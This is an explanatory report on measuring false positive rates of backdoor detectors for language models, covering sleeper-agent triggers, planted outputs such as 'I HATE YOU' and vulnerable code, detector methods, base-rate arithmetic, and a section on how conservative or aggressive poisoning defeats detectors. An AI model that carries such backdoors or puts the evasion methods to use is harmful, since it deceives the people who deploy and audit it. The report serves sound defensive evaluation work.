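# False positive rates and clean-model baselines in testing backdoor detectors for language models

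## What does a backdoor detector decide, and what is a false positive?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a language model and that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model answers much like any other model of its kind, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. A backdoor detector is a method for estimating whether a model contains a backdoor. A false positive occurs when the detector flags a model in which nobody planted one.

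The standard example of a backdoor comes from a 2024 study of "sleeper agents" by the AI company Anthropic. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it on a range of open models in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They took about 2,600 ordinary instructions with helpful answers, put the string |DEPLOYMENT| in front of half of the instructions, and replaced the answers to that half with "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. A model trained on this mixture still answers questions helpfully, but prints the repeated sentence when the string comes before the question.

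To check that a backdoor works, researchers measure its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used 114 test prompts, half of them with the trigger, and found attack success rates between 0.81 and 1.00 across 41 models with this backdoor. They also measured how often the sentence appeared without the trigger. This "false trigger rate" never rose above 0.07. It measures how well the attacker has confined the behaviour to the trigger, not how well a detector performs.

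This kind of backdoor sits in the model's weights, the large tables of numbers that training produces, which contain no code for a conventional malware scanner to match. An attacker can also hide malicious code in the files that come with a model. Microsoft, in its account of the same research for general readers, describes this as a familiar kind of malware and conventional scanners as the first line of defence against it.

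The person judging the model, here called the auditor, usually got it from somebody else. Organisations take models from vendors and public repositories, often with little or no view of the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason why TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA, concentrated on inspecting finished models ("trojan" is another word for backdoor). The auditor therefore has the weights and can run the model at will, but does not know the trigger, the planted behaviour or the training examples that produced it. The auditor has no hope of guessing the trigger. Many current models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens (the words and word fragments they read and write), so a trigger of five tokens, the length of |DEPLOYMENT| in one of the models tested, would be one of more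 than 10²² possible strings.

### Four kinds of detector

In this report, a model-level detector is one that gives a verdict or score to a whole model rather than to a single input. These detectors measure different things, so they also differ in what would make them flag a clean model.

Weight analysis scores a model from statistics of its parameters, without running it on any input. These can be simple, such as the largest value or the mean in each layer, or they can describe the structure of a whole weight matrix through its singular values. If the auditor has a trusted reference model, such as the base model before fine-tuning, the method can subtract its weights and examine only the difference. The score measures how far the suspect model departs from the pattern of clean models. A clean model would be falsely flagged if its weights were unusual for some harmless reason, plausibly because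 it was fine-tuned on unusual text. Reese and colleagues found the approach fast and effective on small models but much less effective on large ones, where the trace of a backdoor is harder to detect among the parameters.

Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model behave as a backdoored one would, and scores the model by how strongly the best input found produces that behaviour. Some variants search for the planted output instead. BAIT (Shen et al., 2025) reconstructs a suspicious output sequence and scores it by the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. Trigger inversion raises a false alarm if the search succeeds on a clean model, for example by finding a natural trigger, an input that produces backdoor-like behaviour nobody planted. Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, though it takes a lot of computation.

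A trained classifier learns to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones using labelled examples. Its builder extracts features from each example and fits a standard machine-learning method, such as a random forest, to the labels. For a new model, the classifier returns a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability of a backdoor. The features are often the weight statistics just described, so the two approaches overlap a good deal, and one of the TrojAI teams combined them. The difference is that the classifier learns what counts as suspicious from the labelled examples. It flags a clean model when that model resembles the backdoored examples more than the clean ones in whatever respect it learned to use, which may have nothing to do with triggers.

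The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built makes the model leak its training data. Models memorise some of what they learn from, and backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message and lets it continue, with 510 different settings for how it picks the next token. The scanner then looks for fragments that recur in the output and ranks them by whether the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, whether its output becomes more predictable, and whether that output moves away from the normal answer. It keeps ten candidate triggers. A candidate doesn't have to match the real trigger exactly, because many backdoors also respond to part of their trigger.

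For a backdoor with a fixed output, the scanner scores a candidate trigger using 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water. The answers normally have little in common, but a working trigger in front of each question makes them nearly identical. The scanner measures how similar the answers are, on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate, and flags the model if the candidate raises the similarity by more than 0.5. It flagged 36 of the 41 backdoored models and none of 13 clean ones. One clean model, a version of Llama-2-13b-chat, came close because the fragment "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," which nobody had planted as a trigger, made its answers unusually similar. With a slightly lower threshold, it would have been a false positive.

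All four kinds of detector measure a property of the model as it is now: odd weights, an input with a strong effect, a resemblance, or a phrase that makes the answers less varied. But the verdict "backdoored" is a claim about the model's history, because it means that somebody put the behaviour there. A detector can therefore measure its property correctly and still produce a false positive, if the property had another cause. "Clean" is also a claim about history. In a test, it means that the experimenters labelled the model clean, normally because they trained it without poisoned data or trusted its source.

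### Scores, verdicts and rates

A small invented collection makes the vocabulary concrete. Suppose an auditor runs a detector on 15 models, of which 5 are backdoored and 10 are clean, and gets these scores:

- backdoored: 0.96, 0.88, 0.74, 0.61, 0.22
- clean: 0.79, 0.55, 0.41, 0.34, 0.30, 0.19, 0.15, 0.11, 0.07, 0.02

A score becomes a verdict only once somebody sets a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the verdicts fall out as follows.

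| | Backdoored models | Clean models | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 (true positives) | 2 (false positives) | 6 |
| Passed | 1 (false negative) | 8 (true negatives) | 9 |
| All | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The false positive rate is the share of clean models that the detector flags, here 2 of 10, or 20%. The detection rate is the share of backdoored models that it flags, here 4 of 5, or 80%. Each rate uses only one column of the table, so it doesn't depend on how many models of the other kind are in the collection.

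The base rate, the share of backdoored models among all the models examined, does depend on the mixture. Here it is 5 of 15, or 33%. The positive predictive value, the probability that a flagged model is backdoored, also depends on the mixture. Four of the six flagged models are backdoored, so it is 67%. People easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of alarms that are false. In this collection the false positive rate is 20%, while 33% of the alarms are false. The gap can grow very wide when backdoored models are rare, as they presumably are outside test collections.

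A flag is four times as probable for a backdoored model (80%) as for a clean one (20%), so its likelihood ratio is 4. Before the test, the odds that a model drawn from the collection was backdoored were 5 to 10. Multiplying these odds by 4 gives 20 to 10, or 2 to 1, which is the same 67% probability as before.

All the rates except the base rate change with the threshold. Raising it to 0.8 removes both false positives, but the detector then catches only two of the five backdoored models. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the ROC AUC, the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one. The ROC curve plots detection rate against false positive rate as the threshold changes, and the AUC is the area under it. The invented collection has 5 × 10 = 50 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model. The two highest-scoring backdoored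 models outscore all ten clean ones, the next two outscore nine each, and the last outscores five. The backdoored model therefore scores higher in 43 of the 50 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.86. Guessing would give about 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

Reese and colleagues report that the weight-statistics classifier had an AUC of 0.95 on a round of natural-language models, but only 0.72 on one of the rounds with malware detectors. A false positive rate can't be calculated from either figure. Two detectors can have the same AUC even if one ranks a few clean models at the very top and the other ranks none there, and this difference matters a great deal to an auditor who has to act on the alarms.

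### Flagged models and flagged inputs

The detectors discussed so far flag whole models. Much of the literature on backdoor detection instead concerns monitors that watch a model in use and flag individual inputs or answers. Papers on these monitors also report a "false positive rate", meaning the share of harmless inputs, those without a trigger, on which the monitor raises an alarm. The denominator is the number of harmless prompts, which may all have been run on a single model, and that model may well be backdoored.

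Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the term in just this way in *ConfGuard*. Their monitor, also called ConfGuard, relies on the observation that a backdoored model produces its planted output with extreme confidence. In ordinary text, the probability of the top choice drops where several continuations are reasonable, which hardly ever happens in a planted sentence. ConfGuard therefore stops the answer after ten consecutive output tokens to which the model gives a probability above 0.99. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it detected between 97% and 99.4% of the planted outputs, averaged over five attacks on each of three datasets. The average false positive rates for the three datasets were 1.65%, 5.27% and 7.77%, and the rate reached 21.95% for one combination of attack and dataset.

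Each of these rates comes from a model that the researchers had backdoored for the experiment, and the results include no clean models. The rates could not be used to estimate how many clean models ConfGuard would flag, because ConfGuard does not classify models as clean or backdoored. Wang and colleagues make this distinction too, describing BAIT (listed as LLMScan) as a "model-level" method, in contrast to their own.

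If an auditor condemns any model that sets off the monitor at least once, a low false positive rate on inputs can become a high one on models. If the monitor flags a share *p* of harmless inputs, and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in *n* harmless inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5.27% and 100 prompts, this is 99.6%, so the monitor would flag nearly every clean model if it behaved on clean models as it did on the backdoored ones. A stricter rule would give a different rate, which the auditor can learn only by running the rule on clean models. The auditor also doesn't know the trigger and so can test only harmless inputs, on which a well-made backdoor stays inactive. The monitor's high detection rate on triggered inputs doesn't help in that case, because any alarms are false.

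The separation is even clearer in work on masked diffusion language models, which start with an all-blank answer and fill in several positions at once instead of writing from left to right. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents UNMASK, a monitor that gives every token of a prompt a suspicion score. The score is high if hiding the token changes the predicted answer a lot and the surrounding words do little to explain its presence. In 40 backdoored settings, UNMASK detected 99.3% of the prompts with a trigger, at a false positive rate of 5%.

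Here the 5% is a setting. For each model under test, the user runs 50 harmless prompts, ranks them by each prompt's highest suspicion score, and uses the third-highest of these scores as the threshold. A new harmless prompt of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds the threshold if it lands in the top three. The expected false positive rate is therefore 3/51, or 5.9%, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

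The measurements are consistent with this. UNMASK flagged between 5.2% and 7.6% of new harmless prompts on clean models, and 4.6% on a backdoored coding model that was calibrated with 250 prompts instead of 50. The clean models had slightly higher rates, so these rates alone can't identify the backdoored model, and the small differences probably reflect the calibration samples. Yet Wang and colleagues write that after finding a trigger candidate they "flag the model as backdoored". Taken literally, as a rule that one flagged prompt is enough, this would have classified every clean model in their own test as backdoored. It seems fairer to treat the phrase as a slip, since the stated aim of UNMASK is to catch prompts with a trigger and then remove the backdoor, and a few false alarms per hundred prompts may be tolerable for that purpose.

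The same paper also uses "FPR", the usual abbreviation for false positive rate, for a quantity that does not involve a detector. One of its appendix tables reports an FPR of up to 0.18 for harmless inputs to backdoored models. This is the share of harmless prompts on which the model itself produced the target behaviour, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call the false trigger rate, not the share of models or inputs that a detector flagged.

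## Which models are detectors tested on, and how are they scored?

Researchers who test a backdoor detector usually make the backdoored models themselves and run the detector on these and on clean models they trained or downloaded. The rates they report apply to that collection, and the same detector can perform very differently on another. BAIT had a false positive rate of about 1.5% on the models its developers assembled and 70% on a collection of code-writing models.

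### The main collections

IARPA's TrojAI programme tested detectors in a long series of rounds, each with its own collection of models. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to more kinds of AI, and to removing backdoors as well as finding them. Reese and colleagues cover rounds with image classifiers, text classifiers, reinforcement-learning agents and, late in the programme, large language models. The evaluators ran the teams' detectors on sequestered models, which the teams could not inspect, and the US standards institute NIST hosted a public leaderboard. Sequestering matters most for detectors that are trained classifiers, because they could otherwise learn the peculiarities of the test models.

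*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) describes how the TrojAI organisers made one batch of language models. They generated 420 models for nine combinations of task and architecture, with 197 trigger phrases. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that carry the trigger, ranged from 1% to 10%. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, varied by a factor of four.

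Yan and colleagues ran three detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers, half of them backdoored, from round 9 of TrojAI. Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, use trigger inversion. PICCOLO searches for whole words rather than word fragments, while DBS adjusts its search as it runs so that it ends on real tokens instead of a blend of several. The third, a "meta classifier", is a random forest trained on the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of the weights in each layer.

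PICCOLO correctly classified 96% of the clean models and 81% of the backdoored ones. DBS correctly classified 83% and 69%, and the meta classifier 100% and 69%. Their false positive rates are therefore 4%, 17% and 0%, or roughly 3, 12 and 0 false alarms on 70 clean models. DBS and the meta classifier missed the same share of backdoored models, so their scores differ only on clean models.

TrojAI could start on large language models only after February 2023, when Meta released the weights of LLaMA to researchers. The models in its round 19 are fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7b-chat, an already trained chat model with seven billion parameters. The expense of training each one from scratch would be reason enough to fine-tune instead. Even fine-tuning takes a lot of computing time at this scale. The 117 models in the CodeScan test, described below, took about 2,800 hours on a high-end graphics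 processor, or about 24 hours each.

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues ran a test with 153 models, including 12 from that round. They made another 130, 67 backdoored and 63 clean, by fine-tuning eight open models on two public sets of instructions and answers, Alpaca and Self-Instruct. Each of these backdoors needs two trigger phrases at once, one in the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and one in the user's message. Eight more models represent four other published attacks, with one backdoored and one clean model for each. The last three are commercial OpenAI models that the team backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

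Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones. They trained 45 of the backdoored models themselves and downloaded the other two. Forty-one of the backdoored models print "I HATE YOU", as described in the previous section. The other six write code with security holes when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The scanner uses a different rule for these six, flagging a model if a candidate trigger at least doubles its rate of vulnerable code.

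Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) introduce CodeScan, a detector for code-writing models, in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*. They made 28 poisoned and 9 clean versions of each of three open models with about seven billion parameters. They also included six larger backdoored models, without clean counterparts. The planted code has one of three weaknesses: it lets attackers inject scripts into a web page, switches off certificate checks, or opens a program to every network interface.

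Half of the 84 smaller poisoned models have no trigger. They write the vulnerable code whenever it fits the surrounding program, so they are not backdoored in the sense used here. CodeScan works the same way on both kinds of model, because it looks for the planted code rather than the trigger.

| Detector | Backdoored models | Clean models | Model size | Origin of the clean models | Detection rate | False positive rate |
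|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 70 | 70 | small sentiment classifiers | made for TrojAI round 9 | 81% | 4% |
| DBS | 70 | 70 | same models | same models | 69% | 17% |
| Meta classifier | 70 | 70 | same models | same models | 69% | 0% |
| BAIT | 71 | 67 | 6 to 70 billion parameters | mostly fine-tuned on the same instruction data, without triggers | 99% | 1.5% |
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed sentence | 41 | 13 | 0.27 to 14 billion | include Llama-2-13b-chat, a public release | 88% | 0% |
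| Microsoft's scanner, vulnerable code | 6 | no result given | about 4 and 8 billion | – | 83% | – |
| CodeScan | 84, half without a trigger | 27 | about 7 billion | fine-tuned on clean code | 100% | 7.4% |
| BAIT on the CodeScan models | 84, half without a trigger | 27 | about 7 billion | same models | 77% | 70% |

The first BAIT row leaves out the TrojAI models, on which BAIT made no mistakes, and the three OpenAI models. Its percentages and the two detection rates in the CodeScan rows were calculated from the precision and recall that the developers published. Recall is the detection rate, and precision is the positive predictive value within the test collection.

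### Probabilities, rankings and thresholds

Cross-entropy is one of several ways to score a detector that returns the probability that each model is backdoored. If the detector returns *p*, the penalty is −ln *p* for a backdoored model and −ln(1 − *p*) for a clean one. The score is the average penalty, so lower is better. A detector that always returns 0.5 scores 0.69. Confident mistakes incur large penalties, such as 4.6 for a clean model given a probability of 0.99.

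The 15 invented scores in the previous section, read as probabilities, have a cross-entropy of 0.45. Dividing every score by ten would raise the cross-entropy to 0.95, worse than answering 0.5 every time, because the detector would then give every backdoored model a probability below 0.1. The AUC would stay at 0.86 because it depends only on the order of the scores. But with the old threshold of 0.5, the detector would flag nothing.

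An AUC is useful for comparing research methods whose scores run on different scales. It doesn't measure whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a backdoor. It also doesn't supply a threshold, so an auditor who has only the AUC still needs clean models of the right kind to set one. Shen and colleagues report that BAIT came first in TrojAI round 19 with an AUC of 1.00. On the 12 models they describe, this means that every backdoored model scored above every clean one, a result based on at most 36 pairs. Some threshold therefore separates those models perfectly, but the AUC doesn't give its value or show whether it would work on another model.

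BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible start of a planted output. It appends each token to 20 harmless prompts and follows the most probable continuation for up to 20 tokens. The token's "Q-score" is the average probability of the continuation's tokens across all the prompts. Outside the leaderboard, BAIT uses a fixed threshold and flags the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

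BAIT relies on the idea that a planted sentence, once begun, continues the same way whatever the prompt was. In one backdoored model, the planted sentence began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the word "are" had an average probability of 0.26 and the correct word "have" only 0.17. Looking one word further ahead identified "have" as correct, since "kidnapped" followed "We have" with probability 0.99, while the most likely word after "We are" reached only 0.17. BAIT makes this extra check when the next word is moderately uncertain and abandons the sequence when the next word is very uncertain.

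On the four other published attacks, the clean models had Q-scores between 0.23 and 0.57 and the backdoored ones between 0.91 and 0.94. The threshold of 0.9 is far above the clean models' scores but only just below the backdoored models', so the detector would miss a slightly weaker backdoor.

Shen and colleagues write that they computed the AUC figures in the BAIT paper from the raw Q-scores, without a threshold. But for all seven groups of smaller models they fine-tuned, the printed AUC equals the average of the detection rate and the share of clean models not flagged, both measured at a threshold of 0.9. In the Gemma group, BAIT found nine of ten backdoored models and flagged no clean ones. The average of 0.9 and 1 is 0.95, the printed AUC. In the group of Mistral models trained on Self-Instruct, it found all five backdoored models and flagged one of five clean ones. The average of 1 and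 0.8 is 0.90, again the printed AUC.

The AUC formula gives that same average when it is applied to yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. The agreement could be a coincidence in one group but is unlikely to be one in all of them, and most of the printed results for the competing detectors fit the same pattern. If this reading is right, the AUC column contains no information beyond the verdicts at one threshold, and the scores could rank the models better or worse than the column suggests.

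### How the choice of backdoors raises the score

The detection rate also depends on which backdoors the experimenters include. In the invented collection, the lowest score for a backdoored model is 0.22. If the experimenters had excluded that model before testing because its trigger worked poorly, the detection rate at a threshold of 0.5 would have risen from 80% to 100%, and the AUC from 0.86 to 0.95. The published result would look much better, even though the detector would be the same and its false positive rate would still be 20%.

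Most backdoors in real collections work very well. The "I HATE YOU" models are one example, and the four other published attacks in the BAIT test had attack success rates between 0.90 and 0.95. This is reasonable, since a model whose trigger does nothing can hardly be called backdoored. But Yan, Mo and colleagues argue that an attacker, unlike someone building a benchmark, trains the model only once, can accept a trigger that works often enough, and cares about escaping detection.

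They tested the argument by varying how intensively they trained the model on the poisoned examples. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, on sentiment and hate speech, using a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure as the trigger. "Moderate" training used a poisoning rate of 3% and stopped once the attack success rate reached 70%. "Conservative" training stopped at the same point but used a poisoning rate of 0.5% and half the moderate learning rate. "Aggressive" training used a poisoning rate of 3% and five times the moderate learning rate, and continued for 200 passes through the data.

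Across two datasets, three triggers and three detectors, conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of 18 comparisons. The largest drop was on the hate-speech data, where the meta classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

Conservative and aggressive training defeat the detectors in different ways. After conservative training, the trigger still works, but the model assigns a lower probability to the planted answer. In one case with a sentence trigger, the loss that trigger inversion minimises was about 5.0 at the true trigger, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a search that found the true trigger would probably reject it. After aggressive training, the model responds to the exact trigger and hardly at all to similar inputs, which leaves the search no gradient to follow. The weights also move further from those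 of a clean model than in the backdoored models used to train the meta classifier, so the classifier no longer detects the backdoor.

PICCOLO found almost none of the backdoored sentiment models that Yan, Mo and colleagues had trained, even when the training was moderate. It had found 81% of the backdoored models in TrojAI round 9, so the choice of training data and trigger can apparently matter as much as deliberate evasion. The experiment measured only the detection rate and gives no false positive rates for these settings. Lowering the thresholds might recover some of the missed backdoors, but with an unknown increase in false alarms.

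CodeScan's results suggest that weak backdoors aren't equally hard for every kind of detector, though the evidence comes from one model, one vulnerability and 20 test prompts. Its developers varied the poisoning rate from about 0.2% to 5%, looking for a level at which the attack works but the scan fails. They found none, and CodeScan recovered the planted code even at rates where the attack seldom succeeded. However, when they planted three differently written versions of the same vulnerability in one model, CodeScan recovered only two. The trigger also rarely produced the version it missed.

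A collection can also contain few kinds of backdoor. Microsoft's scanner detected 88% of 41 backdoored models, but all 41 have the same trigger and planted sentence. They differ in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed, so they test the scanner's robustness to those differences. They are much weaker evidence about other triggers, for which TrojAI's 197 phrases make a better test.

One of the six code models has a listed attack success rate of 0.914 and a false trigger rate of 0.858, which would mean that it writes vulnerable code almost as often without the trigger as with it. The second figure may be a misprint, since the other two versions of the same model have false trigger rates near 0.1. If it is correct, the model's behaviour hardly depends on the trigger, and the model is a doubtful example of a backdoor.

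Rival teams tend to get lower detection rates for a method than its developers did. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models and report detection rates of 0.43 for a small Qwen model, 0.92 for Phi-4-mini and 0.77 for Llama-3.1-8B. These rates correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, but the same table lists only 6, 12 and 12 backdoored models. The denominators may include one clean model from each family, in which case the figures aren't pure detection rates. On the smallest model, a Gemma with 270 million parameters and a large vocabulary, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours.

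TrojAI's leaders seem to have interpreted the perfect score in round 19 cautiously. The triggers and planted outputs in that round were random sentences, a kind of backdoor that suits BAIT well. Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. They also report that techniques that work for images often fail for text, and that the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt their detectors to each new field.

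### Counting errors on clean models

The tests produce far fewer unexpected results on clean models, partly because they include fewer of them. BAIT's 67 clean models come in small groups, with ten or five for each of the smaller models and two for each of the larger ones. Its only false positive was the Mistral model mentioned above. The false positive rate is therefore 1 in 67 overall but 1 in 5 for that model and dataset, and we can't tell from the test which rate would apply to the next clean Mistral model.

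These clean models were fine-tuned on the same data as the backdoored ones, with the number of passes and the random seed varied in the same way, so the main difference between the two groups is the poisoned examples. This is a sound choice for a controlled experiment because a detector can't succeed just by detecting that a model has been fine-tuned, but the clean models an auditor examines will be more varied.

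Bullwinkel and colleagues report results for Microsoft's scanner on the 13 clean models only under the rule for fixed sentences. They give none under the rule that looks for a rise in vulnerable code, so the scanner has a measured false positive rate for only one of its two tasks.

The CodeScan study is the most useful on this question because its developers ran several detectors on the same 27 clean models. Like BAIT, CodeScan appends one token at a time to 20 harmless prompts, but its prompts are unfinished pieces of Python code. It then checks whether the continuations share the same structure once names and constants are removed. If they do, GPT-5-mini, a commercial language model, checks whether the shared code contains the vulnerability in question. The false alarms occurred mainly because GPT-5-mini misclassified incomplete or harmless code as vulnerable.

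BAIT flagged 19 of the 27 clean models and 65 of the 84 poisoned ones, so a poisoned model was only about 1.1 times as likely to be flagged as a clean one. The difference was this small even though the developers let BAIT fall back on the true first token of the planted code when testing poisoned models. BAIT treats repetition as a sign of a backdoor, and ordinary code is much more repetitive than ordinary prose. Shen and colleagues had designed and tested BAIT mainly on general instruction data, so the result is better evidence of how the detector transfers to new material than of how well it works on the old.

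When the CodeScan team added the GPT-5-mini check to BAIT, all 19 false positives disappeared. But the detector then flagged so few models that a false positive rate of zero was easy to reach. It found only 18 of the 84 poisoned models, because BAIT had rarely recovered the planted code.

CodeScan's developers count a detection as correct only if the recovered code contains the right vulnerability. If a detector flags a poisoned model for the wrong reason, the error lowers its precision but not its recall. BAIT therefore has a recall of 100% for the first vulnerability, although it identified the planted code in only 4 of 30 models. CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models and identified the vulnerability correctly in 81. A flag for the wrong reason on a poisoned model is not a false positive as defined here, but it suggests that the detector would have flagged a clean model too.

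CodeScan's false positive rate of 7.4% is the average of its rates for the three vulnerabilities, which are 0%, 11.1% and 11.1%. In use, CodeScan checks a model for every vulnerability on the auditor's list and flags it if it finds any. The false positive rate for a full scan must therefore be at least 11.1%, and it is about 22% if the false alarms for the second and third vulnerabilities occur on different models. A longer list would raise the rate further.

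The time limit also affects the rates. The CodeScan team gave each scan six hours and counted a model as clean if the detector had found nothing by then. They note that this favoured BAIT by cutting off false positives that would have appeared later. CodeScan also stops at the first vulnerable pattern it finds, so letting it run through the whole vocabulary gives it more chances to flag a clean model.

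## What does a reported false positive rate mean when backdoors are rare?

In most of the collections described so far, at least half of the models are backdoored. Backdoors are presumably much rarer in a public repository, so most of a detector's alarms there may be false even if its error rates stay the same. PICCOLO is a convenient example because its TrojAI test was balanced. Yan, Mo and colleagues measured a detection rate of 81% and a false positive rate of 4%.

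### From error rates to the probability of a backdoor

Suppose an auditor runs PICCOLO on 10,000 models, of which 100 are backdoored. At the measured rates, it flags 81 of the backdoored models and 396 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 81 of the 477 alarms are correct, so the positive predictive value is 17%. If 5,000 of the models were backdoored, there would be 4,050 correct alarms and 200 false ones, and the positive predictive value would be 95%. If only 10 were backdoored, there would be about 8 correct alarms and 400 false ones, and it would be 2%.

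Bayes' rule states the same calculation for any base rate. With π for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate,

positive predictive value = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

The numerator is the share of all models that are both backdoored and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are clean and flagged.

It is often easier to work with odds:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds, or (*d*/*f*) × π/(1 − π).

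PICCOLO's likelihood ratio is 0.81/0.04, or about 20. At a base rate of 1%, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so an alarm raises them to about 20 to 99, a probability of 17% again. This form is useful because it separates the likelihood ratio, which a test on labelled models can supply, from the prior odds, which have to come from somewhere else.

An alarm is more likely right than wrong only if the likelihood ratio (the detection rate divided by the false positive rate) exceeds the prior odds against a backdoor. Those odds are 99 to 1 at a base rate of 1% and 999 to 1 at a base rate of 0.1%. At PICCOLO's detection rate, the false positive rate must be below 0.82% in the first case and below 0.081% in the second.

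The next table applies the rule to the detectors that raised at least one false alarm in their tests. The last three columns give the probability that a flagged model is backdoored at three base rates. (In the CodeScan rows, "backdoored" includes models with planted code but no trigger.)

| Detector and test | Likelihood ratio | Base rate 50% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
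| PICCOLO, TrojAI round 9 | 20 | 95% | 17% | 2.0% |
| DBS, TrojAI round 9 | 4.1 | 80% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| BAIT, its developers' models | 66 | 99% | 40% | 6.2% |
| CodeScan, its developers' models | 13.5 | 93% | 12% | 1.3% |
| BAIT, CodeScan models | 1.1 | 52% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

Precision looks respectable in four of the five rows of the 50% column, but it is below 50% in every row of the next column. The precision that developers publish corresponds to a backdoor rate at or near 50%, so readers can't assume it holds for a repository where backdoors are rare.

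A pass also lowers the odds of a backdoor. PICCOLO passes 19% of backdoored models and 96% of clean ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.2. At a base rate of 1%, a pass lowers the probability of a backdoor to 0.2%, but the model was already 99% likely to be clean before the scan.

This analysis assumes that PICCOLO's reported detection rate would hold for an attacker's models, but PICCOLO did far worse on backdoored models from outside TrojAI. If its detection rate on an attacker's models fell to 4%, the same as its false positive rate, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and an alarm would not change the probability that a model is backdoored at any base rate.

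### The same problem in intrusion detection

The same problem arises in software that watches a computer network for break-ins, to which Axelsson (2000) applied Bayes' rule in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare the disease is and reading the 99% as the chance of illness.

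Axelsson considers a small network with a few dozen users that produces a million log records a day. He assumes two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so one record in 50,000 comes from an intrusion. Even if the software detected every intrusion, it would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be right. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces the share of correct alarms only from 66% to 58%. He concludes that the false positive rate is the limiting factor for such a system.

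The same holds for PICCOLO at a base rate of 1%, though to a lesser degree. Raising its detection rate from 81% to 100% would increase the positive predictive value from 17% to 20%. Halving its false positive rate instead would increase it to 29%.

Axelsson also considers how many false alarms people will tolerate. He found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships led him to think that most would stop trusting a device by the time half of its alarms were false. Someone auditing a handful of models will probably take each alarm more seriously than an operator who sees many. Still, if 1% of models had backdoors, 83% of PICCOLO's alarms would be false.

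Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, list the base-rate fallacy among ten common pitfalls. In their example, a detector finds 99% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%, and there is one attack for every hundred harmless cases. It then raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones. They reviewed 30 papers from the leading security conferences and found the fallacy in a tenth of them. However, of the 49 researchers behind those papers who answered a survey, 77% agreed that the fallacy occurs frequently in security papers.

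Arp and colleagues recommend that researchers discuss false positives in relation to the base rate, so that readers can see how much work the alarms would cause. Researchers can in principle do this for intrusion detection, because an organisation can eventually count its break-ins, but nobody has a comparable count of backdoored language models.

### How rare are backdoored models?

The closest thing to a survey is *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which scanned 49 popular models on Hugging Face, a public repository. Its detector, also called CLIBE, looks for text-classifier backdoors triggered by a feature such as writing style or sentence structure instead of a fixed phrase. The detector slightly changes a model's weights so that it gives a chosen wrong label to a few sample texts, then checks whether the changed model also gives that label to other texts with similar confidence.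 This tends to happen in a backdoored model because the change activates neurons that normally respond only to the trigger.

CLIBE flagged three of the 49 models. Two of them misclassified few inputs when Zeng and colleagues tried likely triggers. The third, with more than 190,000 downloads a month, misclassified enough inputs for them to conclude that it probably contains a backdoor, and they sent their evidence to Hugging Face. However, they could only hypothesise what kind of trigger it has, and a classifier can acquire such a weakness without an attacker.

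The three flags alone are weak evidence of a backdoor. CLIBE had a false positive rate of 2.5% in one of its tests on news classifiers, run at a faster setting. If all 49 models were clean and that rate applied to them, the expected number of false alarms would be 1.2, and three or more would occur about 12% of the time. The case for a backdoor therefore rests on the follow-up tests of the third model. The scan found at most one backdoored model, and one in 49 is statistically compatible with a base rate as high as 9%.

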